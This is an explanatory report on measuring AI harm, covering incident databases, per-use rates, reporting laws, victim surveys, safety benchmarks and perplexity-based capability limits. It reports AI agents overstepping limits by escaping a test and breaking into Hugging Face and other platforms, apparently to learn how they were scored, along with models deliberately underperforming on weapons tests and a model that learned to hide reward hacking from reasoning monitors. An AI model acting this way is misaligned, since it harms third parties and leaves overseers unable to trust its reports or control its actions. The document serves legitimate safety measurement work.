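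Some harms also make better news stories than others. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* uses a June 2026 list of 1,498 incidents, of which 567 involved malicious actors and only 24 were socioeconomic or environmental harms. A fake video of a prime minister selling an investment scheme is an obvious news story, but a slow fall in translators' pay has no particular date and may never be recorded as an incident.

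The OECD tries to adjust for growing media interest by dividing its incident count by the number of AI-related news events. OECD (2026) reported in January that this ratio was stable, although the number of incidents was rising. The ratio is useful for studying news coverage, but it does not measure risk. If newspapers published twice as many stories about AI companies' profits, the ratio would fall even if the number of people harmed stayed the same.

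### Incidents per use

A better adjustment would divide the number of harms by the number of times they could have occurred. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) calls the lack of this denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance.

Suppose newspapers report 100 incidents in a year when people use a type of AI system 10 million times, and 200 the next year, when people use it 30 million times. The number of reported incidents doubles, but the rate falls by a third, from 10 to 6.7 per million uses. The rate of actual incidents also falls by a third if newspapers report the same share of incidents in both years. The table shows what happens if that share changes.

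| Year | Reported incidents | Share of incidents reported | Actual incidents | Uses | Actual incidents per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 40% | 250 | 10 million | 25.0 |
| Second year, same reporting | 200 | 40% | 500 | 30 million | 16.7 |
| Second year, better reporting | 200 | 80% | 250 | 30 million | 8.3 |
| Second year, worse reporting | 200 | 20% | 1,000 | 30 million | 33.3 |

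The same doubling of incidents in the news could therefore mean that the risk per use fell by two thirds or rose by one third. To tell which, a government needs to know how many people use the system and what share of incidents it hears about.

Harm can also increase while the incident rate falls. In the second row, each use has become safer, but the number of incidents has doubled. McGregor therefore recommends tracking harm and exposure separately, and gives the example of self-driving cars, which are becoming safer per mile while companies put more of them on the road.

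Incident rates are easiest to measure for self-driving cars, because regulators can learn how many crashes the cars have and how many miles they drive. They can then compare crashes per mile across companies and years, but the comparison is fair only if the driving conditions are similar, since a quiet suburb is easier to drive in than a city centre. Crash rates also leave out some harms. For example, the AI Incident Database includes a report that a robotaxi obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, which would not count as a crash.

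Santoro cites an estimate that 99 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, use software to track job applicants. But almost nobody knows how many applicants AI has screened, the denominator for a rate of harm in hiring, because employers do not have to disclose when AI influences a decision. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), researchers do not agree on which denominator to use. They could divide the number of harms by the number of fakes produced, the number of people who saw one, or the number of situations in which a fake could do damage.

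Medicine has better records but several possible denominators. Imagine that a hospital finds 12 cases in a month in which AI may have contributed to harm:

| Denominator | Number in the month | Harmful cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every output from an AI system | 600,000 | 0.02 |
| Every decision in which a clinician responded to AI advice | 20,000 | 0.6 |
| Every patient visit in which an AI system was active | 4,000 | 3.0 |

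The first rate is easy to manipulate. If a supplier doubled the number of routine outputs that no doctor reads, the rate would halve, but no patient would be safer. The number of decisions that AI influenced is a more relevant denominator, but most electronic records do not identify those decisions. Even a good rate would not show that AI caused the harm, because some patients would have been harmed under a doctor working alone. Researchers would need to compare similar patients treated with and without AI.

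An average can also hide harm to a small group. If 5 per 1,000 patients are harmed in a group of 9,000, and 50 per 1,000 in a group of 1,000, the overall rate is only 9.5 per 1,000. Santoro wants hospitals to publish separate rates by race, gender and type of insurance.

### Estimating the missing cases

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two incomplete lists. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

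Suppose criminals commit 1,000 voice-cloning frauds in a country in one year. A database built from news reports contains 200 of them, and banks' complaint records contain 300. Researchers who compare the lists find 60 cases on both. The database therefore contains a fifth of the cases that the banks know about. If it also contains a fifth of all the others, the true total is five times 200, or 1,000. As a formula:

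estimated total = (cases on first list × cases on second list) / cases on both lists

The two lists together contain 440 different cases, so the researchers would conclude that 560 are missing from both.

The estimate is correct only if a case on the first list is no more likely than any other case to be on the second. Two lists that rely on the press don't meet this condition. Suppose newspapers cover 250 of the 1,000 frauds, and the first list includes 200 of these and the second 150. If each list misses covered cases at random, 120 cases will be on both.

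| Lists | First list | Second list | On both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News database and bank complaints | 200 | 300 | 60 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two lists based on news | 200 | 150 | 120 | 250 | 1,000 |

The second estimate equals the number of frauds that newspapers covered. The large overlap makes both lists look nearly complete, although neither could have included the 750 frauds that newspapers did not cover. A comparison of the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor would have the same problem.

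Bank records are a better second list, but they are not fully independent of the news either. A victim who loses a lot of money is more likely to complain to the bank and to attract a reporter, which would make the estimate too low. Poor matching would make it too high. If the researchers recognised only 40 of the 60 shared cases, perhaps because the news reports did not name the victims, they would estimate 1,500 frauds.

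Incident reporting can become fairly complete, as it has in parts of aviation. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study estimating that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the American aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. AI incidents will be harder to capture because some are harder to notice. A bird often leaves visible damage, whereas a job applicant rejected by faulty software may receive the same email as every other rejected applicant.

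The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and reports from the public to its monitor. These could supply the independent lists the method needs if the OECD records each case's source.

### How much one incident should count

Even a complete list of incidents would not settle how much weight each one should have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an internal test of their cybersecurity skills. About 700 agents took part, according to an account in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, but the database counts the event as one incident with 12 reports.

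The OECD's monitor has at least ten entries about the Hugging Face hack, from *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, to *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), dated 6 September. The four-day limit explains many of the repeats, since newspapers kept publishing new details for weeks, but it doesn't explain why two entries are dated 28 July. Some of the ten also cover other events, such as the takeover of the German website, so not all of them are pure duplicates.

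Someone could also count victims. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) mentions Hugging Face and four other platforms, which would make five. A regulator who wants to know how many companies were harmed should use that figure. For someone studying how often developers lose control of their systems, a count of one is better, because the agents acted together during the same evaluation. The figure of 700 helps describe the size of the failure, but it doesn't make the event 700 times as harmful as a break-in by a single agent.

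The AI Incident Database records each incident as one entry, however severe it is. Between May and July 2026 it added a college ceremony at which an AI system reportedly misread graduates' names, a moderation system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and a deadly strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system was reportedly involved. A country could therefore halve its incident count by preventing many minor mistakes, even if deaths from AI incidents rose.

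A count of victims or of harmful images would give more weight to large events, but the results would depend heavily on a few uncertain figures. TIME cites an estimate that xAI's Grok model was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. If researchers counted each image, one day's images would outnumber all the incidents in both lists. Adding up the money lost would create the same problem. The disputed Binance theft was as large as 450,000 frauds of $14,000, the amount that a woman in Ontario reportedly lost to a fake video of the YouTube star MrBeast. One decision about whether AI played a part in the Binance theft could therefore determine whether AI fraud appeared to rise or fall that year.

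Severity scores are a compromise, but *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* notes that they are often noisy and that the people assigning them may disagree. Publishing deaths, injuries, people affected and money lost as separate series would be safer than combining them. Readers could then see that a jump in losses came from one theft.

### Why companies do not report

Companies that build AI systems know things that journalists do not, such as how often a model has failed in the same way before, but they have good reasons to keep quiet. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that a person who sues a company for damages must show that harm occurred. A company that writes a candid account of a failure may have to hand it to the victim's lawyers. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and the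 plaintiffs in about 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting for the outcome.

Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports but don't call them incidents. McGregor advises them to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This could make products safer, but it would do little to improve the public count of incidents and might make it harder for victims to prove what happened.

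Governments could require reports, but a system designed to punish companies discourages them from being frank. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and found that few systems combine learning from mistakes with holding companies responsible. They consider the Aviation Safety Reporting System the best model for voluntary reporting. The American aviation regulator chose NASA to run it. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it can promise anonymity and some protection from liability, so pilots and other staff have more reason to trust it.

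A voluntary reporting system is valuable for finding out why things go wrong, but it is a poor source of statistics. If pilots come to trust it more, they will send more reports even if flying is no more dangerous. A government would need mandatory reports or a survey to measure a trend, and could use voluntary reports to explain it.

McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents, because companies and officials have long shared information about software weaknesses. That may be the easiest place to start politically. A count of security incidents would include the Hugging Face break-in but few cases of discrimination or bad medical advice, so officials would have to avoid presenting it as a count of all harm from AI.

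### What the law requires

By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea required incident reports specifically for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. China's rules, from August 2023, require companies to report illegal content, which serves a different purpose from tracking accidents.

The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules on reporting serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The first set, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents without undue delay. The European Commission gained the power to fine these providers a year later. The second set applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and normally allows 15 days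 for a report, or ten after a death. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for many high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, which would also postpone incident reporting for those systems. However, Santoro, writing in April 2026, expected the Act's reporting provisions to take effect that August.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also sets up a way for the public to report incidents. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No injuries were reported in the Hugging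 Face break-in, which probably explains why California officials said it fell below the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and its rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. H.R. 9333, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "hazard", "accident" and "misuse" and create a path towards federal reporting. McGregor describes the bill's starting points as voluntary and expects a difficult political argument over definitions and thresholds.

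In November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on human control of AI, the "Manchester Compact", which would include the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain plans to seek support for it in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies. If countries kept their own definitions of an incident, the compact could produce more reports without making national totals comparable.

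High reporting thresholds keep regulators from receiving too many trivial reports, but they leave out the ordinary frauds and wrongful rejections that affect many more people. They also give companies a reason to judge an event less serious than it was, as some ambulance trusts did when deciding which calls were life-threatening. Companies can also report only the incidents they notice. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to detect the breach for days. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly attributed the attack to its models.

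### Asking people about harm

A population survey avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on journalists or on companies' willingness to report. It works much like the survey of crime victims, and it has a natural denominator, the number of people interviewed.

Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries about fake sexual images, and 2.2 per cent, or about 350 people, said they had been victims. The AI Incident Database, which covers the whole world, added 12 incidents of synthetic sexual abuse between May and July 2026. The two figures cover different periods, and one incident can have many victims, but the gap suggests that very few cases reach the news. The survey may also miss some victims, because some never learn that an image exists and others may not want to tell a stranger about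 it.

A government would need a large sample to follow a trend. If 1 per cent of adults lost money to AI fraud each year, a random sample of 10,000 adults would contain about 100 victims, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate would be about 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. The government would need to interview at least 2,300 people each time to detect a fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent, and about 72,000 to detect a fall from 1 to 0.9 per cent. Adding a few questions to an existing crime survey would be much cheaper than starting a new one of that size.

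The questions would need careful wording, because a victim may not know whether a caller's voice was cloned. Interviewers could ask about all frauds first and then about signs of AI, such as a call in a relative's voice that the relative never made. The total for fraud would be reliable even if the share involving AI was uncertain.

Surveys work badly when victims don't know they were harmed, as when biased software rejects a job applicant. Researchers can test for that harm by sending employers pairs of made-up applications that differ only in one detail, such as a name associated with a particular race. If one version gets fewer interviews across thousands of pairs, the employers are discriminating, but researchers can't tell from the test whether the bias comes from the software or the people using it.

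## Safety test scores for AI models

Surveys and paired job applications measure harm only after an AI system is in use. Companies also test their models before release, often with benchmarks. A safety benchmark might contain 500 requests for help with crimes, and the score might be the share that the model refuses. These scores cost little to produce and are available before anyone is hurt, but estimating the amount of harm in a country from them requires several assumptions.

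### From a test question to a victim

Suppose a benchmark includes a request for a text message that will trick pensioners into revealing their bank passwords. The model refuses, and its developer eventually claims that the model reduces fraud. Each step towards that claim needs a further assumption:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model refused this request | The grader judged the answer correctly |
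| The model refuses 95 per cent of requests for help with fraud | The questions resemble the full range of such requests |
| The model will refuse fraudsters after its release | Fraudsters ask in similar ways, and the model behaves as it did in the test |
| These refusals prevent fraud | Fraudsters cannot easily get the same help elsewhere |
| The country has less fraud | Growth in other kinds of fraud does not cancel the gain |

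Researchers can check the grading fairly easily, but it is not always reliable. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health and used a language model to grade the answers. Its grades matched an expert's exactly on 77 per cent of 30 sampled answers. They differed mainly when the expert saw an implied meaning. Counsellors need to recognise such meanings, for example when a teenager only hints at suicide.

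It is harder to know whether a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model recognised tests of its knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and deliberately did badly on them. Models can also try to find out how a test is scored. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been looking mainly for this information, according to METR, an independent evaluator.

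Most research covers only the early steps in the table. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of fairness, privacy and other ethical principles from 257 papers. About 57 per cent of the measures applied to the model, 43 per cent to its output and only 25 per cent to how people interacted with the output (some fell into more than one group). The papers gave little guidance on how bad a result would have to be before a developer should change the system or keep it off the market.

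### Faults in the benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, focusing on construct validity. It warns that a benchmark can mislead researchers and governments if its tasks are only weakly linked to the concept it is meant to measure.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks specifically about safety. These were the most common limitations:

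| Limitation | Number of benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed set of data | 186 | 89% |
| Test only for known types of risk | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or only on pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Test a single exchange instead of a conversation | 143 | 68% |

A test that uses only single prompts can miss a dangerous failure, because a model that refuses a direct request may answer it after ten harmless-looking questions. A pass-or-fail score can also hide one, because it can give a crude insult the same weight as instructions for a bomb. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those came with a principled reason for the levels used.

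A fixed set of questions can also end up in a model's training data, which would raise its score much as the Texarkana contractors raised their pupils' scores. But fixed questions make scores comparable over time, an advantage that the count of 186 doesn't show. If the questions changed every month, nobody could tell whether a better score came from a safer model or an easier test. Keeping a fixed set of questions secret makes them less likely to end up in training data, and scores from different months can still be compared.

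A narrow benchmark is still useful if people know how narrow it is. The more serious fault may be that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly listed the risks they did not cover, so a buyer could easily mistake an insult test for a general safety test.

### How often people ask

Even an accurate refusal rate does not show how often a model gives a harmful answer, because people make some dangerous requests far more often than others. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

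calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, and with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The last column below applies their formula. (For violence and sexual content, their own table gives figures that do not follow from it.)

| Type of request | Refused in the test | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per million |
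|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The model refused sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, yet it would answer about six times as many sexual requests. This ratio doesn't measure relative harm, since one useful answer to a terrorist could do more harm than thousands of erotic stories. The formula also assumes that the model refuses real requests at the same rate as test requests.

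The trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health also takes into account how many teenagers use each company's service. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5 per cent of the time. But Yu and colleagues assumed that 59 per cent of teenagers used OpenAI's service and 3 per cent used Anthropic's. After allowing for usage and for how poor the answers were, they estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from the OpenAI model as from the Anthropic one. They were estimating exposure to bad answers, and do not claim that any particular number of teenagers came to harm.

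Such calculations can also estimate financial losses from a test score, but with much less certainty. Yu and colleagues start from a test in which GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6 per cent of the time on copyright. They multiply this by the share of users' requests that try to get round the safeguards (about 1 per cent), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (0.2 per cent), 3.6 million requests a year and average damages of $31,591. The result is roughly $14,000 a year. Only the 0.6 per cent comes from the benchmark, and if the rate of legal action were ten times higher, the estimate would be ten times higher too.

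### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A safety score can also improve because models have become better at almost everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Safetywashing*, a name for presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. They collected dozens of models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and reduced them to one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

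With five imaginary models, the comparison might look like this:

| Model | Rank on general capability | Rank on safety test A | Rank on safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. It is 0.9 for test A and 0.3 for test B. A developer that scored better on test A by training a larger model could not credit the improvement to its safety research.

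Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks, though not all, correlated highly with models' general capabilities. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models generally got worse safety scores.

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. A model that knows more medicine may recommend fewer dangerous doses, which benefits patients whether or not the improvement counts as safety research. A weak correlation doesn't show that a test is valid, because scores assigned by coin toss would also have no consistent relationship with capability. The correlation is most useful to a government that funds safety research and wants to know whether its money made a difference. Greater capability can also make a model more dangerous in ways that a given test misses. Yu and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is far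 more capable than GPT-2 but could help with weapon designs that GPT-2 could not produce.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 AI benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity, which Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, introduced with Donald Fiske in 1959. Convergent validity means that tests of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different things do not agree too closely. A safety test that ranks models in the same order as capability tests lacks discriminant validity. Tests for bias can lack convergent validity. Bai and colleagues (2025) found that language models that are explicitly unbiased still form biased associations, so a regulator could reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on which test it used.

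### Google's penalty for shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. One example is taking a shortcut, also called reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. For instance, a model asked to repair a program might change the tests the program has to pass. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning.

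*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's report about a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, words about hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

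In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose that two attempts use the same shortcut, but only one mentions it in the reasoning. A grader that reads the reasoning catches that attempt and lowers its score, while the other may keep its full score. Training then makes the model more likely to use the shortcut without mentioning it, although nobody intended this. Doing the task properly would also avoid the penalty, but on a hard task it might succeed less often than an undetected shortcut.

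A rough calculation separates the visible change from the real one, starting with 100 shortcuts and assuming that they increased in line with the features in the solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Shortcuts mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Frequency of words about hacking (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

On these assumptions, the number of shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by only about 10 per cent. The number of words fell much more, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it mentioned. An overseer who counted words would have thought that the problem had shrunk by three fifths, although in fact it had grown by a quarter.

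Google also did a comparable run in which the grader could not see the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall, though two small runs are not enough to tell how large the effect would be in other models.

Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. One drawback is that developers may read about misbehaviour they have decided not to train against directly, though they can still penalise shortcuts they find in the solutions. Google discovered the shortcuts that did not appear in the reasoning by comparing it with evidence from another source, just as a victim survey can reveal crimes missing from police records.

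### Average and consistent performance

Most benchmark scores are averages, but people who rely on a system may care more about its occasional failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It tests general ability rather than safety. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in each family differ only in details such as names or layout.

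Kelly and colleagues gave each question to 18 models six times. They then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a family four times. If a model gets *c* of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the family. Suppose a model always gets three of the questions right but gets the other one wrong once in six attempts. Its average is 96 per cent, but its chance of getting all 16 answers right is only 5/15, or 33 per cent.

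The table shows results for the five best models and two others.

| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
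| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when all 16 answers had to be right. Small gaps between models also became large. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

These figures probably exaggerate how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individuals also made mistakes, answering 90.8 per cent of the original questions (one per family) correctly, which is below the averages of the best models. Each person answered a question only once, but someone with a 90.8 per cent chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, would get all 16 right only 21 per cent of the time.

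An average refusal rate is a poor guide to safety when one failure is enough to cause serious harm. If a model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with a weapon, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The average is more informative for common, minor harms, such as rude replies.

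Developers can also raise one score at the expense of another. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer these harmless questions in 1.6 per cent of its attempts, which reduced its consistency score by 4.4 points. Making the model less cautious might recover those points but lead it to answer dangerous requests more often.

Scores also depend on a model's settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right in 44.7 per cent of families when it reasoned at length, but in 8.0 per cent when it did not reason. If a company tested a model with long reasoning and sold it with reasoning turned off, the score would not apply to the product it sold.

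### Checking test scores against harm

Tests have advantages over counts of harm. A developer can discover that a model gives bad advice to suicidal teenagers before any teenager asks for it, whereas an incident database can record only what has already gone wrong. Researchers can also repeat a test under controlled conditions, while criminologists cannot repeat a year with different policing. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models the same questions, and Google compared runs with and without visible reasoning.

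Another advantage is that researchers can compare the scores with what happens after a model's release. Yu and colleagues found few attempts to tie safety benchmark scores to an outside standard. They name MEDFAIR as an exception because it links measures of fairness in medical AI to established measures of clinical performance. That makes the scores more relevant to patients, but their health depends on more than accurate diagnosis.

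For chatbots, an independent team could randomly sample real conversations, with users' consent or with identifying details removed, and have people grade the answers. If a model refused 95 per cent of requests for help with fraud in the benchmark but only 70 per cent in the sample, the benchmark questions would be too easy or too unlike real ones. The team could repeat the comparison for each new model, and the benchmark's designers could replace questions that no longer predicted how models behave in use.

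Comparing models could wrongly suggest that refusals reduce fraud. Suppose fraudsters commit 1,000 frauds a year with AI, half with model A and half with model B. Model A's developer then improves its refusals, and fraudsters switch to model B for 400 of the 500 frauds they had committed with model A. Model A now accounts for 100 frauds and model B for 900, so the model with the better test score appears to do a ninth as much harm, but the national total is still 1,000. To find out whether the refusals had prevented any fraud, the government would need a survey of victims that covered every model, including those that anyone can download and run without safeguards.

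## Early warning measures for harms that have not happened

A victim survey can measure AI fraud because fraud has victims every year. But the worst outcomes people fear from AI, such as a system permanently escaping human control or helping someone start a pandemic, have never happened. A count of zero is weak evidence of safety. If a catastrophe were equally likely every year, five years without one would rule out only a yearly chance above 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a yearly chance above 5 per cent would take 59 years without one.

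Governments have to watch for precursors of harms that have not happened. Smoking rates became a leading indicator of lung cancer only after many smokers had died and epidemiologists could compare them with non-smokers. Nobody can make that comparison for an AI catastrophe, so the choice of precursor depends on theory. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about one candidate, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

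### Perplexity

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Researchers then test it on new text and record the probability, *p*, that it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

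log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Two imaginary models might do as follows:

| Word to predict | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 20% |
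| like | 50% | 60% |
| chocolate | 5% | 15% |
| **Log-perplexity** | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| **Perplexity** | 7.4 | 3.8 |

On average, model A is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely words, and model B among four.

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published log-perplexity figures for the company's models, measured on a sample of its code kept out of training. GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.76 and an unreleased model 0.73. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would stay within a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go further. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed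 limits with safeguards before each step, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

A limit is useful only if it leaves time to prepare. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Getting from 0.73 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI about a year and a half at the old rate, but would take about two and a half months at the new one.

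The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous commentator argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then benefited from two years of delayed research at once. The average fall from GPT-4 to the unreleased model was about 0.05 a year, and at that rate 0.70 would be about eight months away. A government planning safeguards would have to decide which rate to use.

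### The case for one shared number

Pachocki has good reasons for choosing perplexity. It reflects a wide range of abilities, and it remains informative after models reach top scores on ordinary benchmarks. It could also give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards high scores on tasks, and so before they have built the system they are worried about.

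Existing laws use a weaker proxy, the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define the most advanced models partly by whether their training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer. Better methods had reduced the calculations needed for a given ability, so the threshold no longer separated the most capable models from the rest. Perplexity would at least reflect those better methods.

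Ajeya Cotra of METR also supports the idea and calls perplexity a "natural metric" for setting limits, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But companies' figures are not yet comparable. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, far below GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, because each company uses its own test data and units. Tokens also differ in length. If one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with a total loss of 760, its average loss per token is 0.76. A model that predicts the whole passage equally well but splits it into 900 longer tokens has an average of 0.84. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but companies would still have to agree on a secret set of test passages.

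### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. The most basic is that loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Four OpenAI models illustrate the problem, using scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

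| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes a model's loss indicates the least it can probably do, but not the most.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a limit would slow progress, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's capability score from its log-perplexity and release date. Among models with equal log-perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 per cent of the progress (95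 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent) would have continued without any improvement in perplexity.

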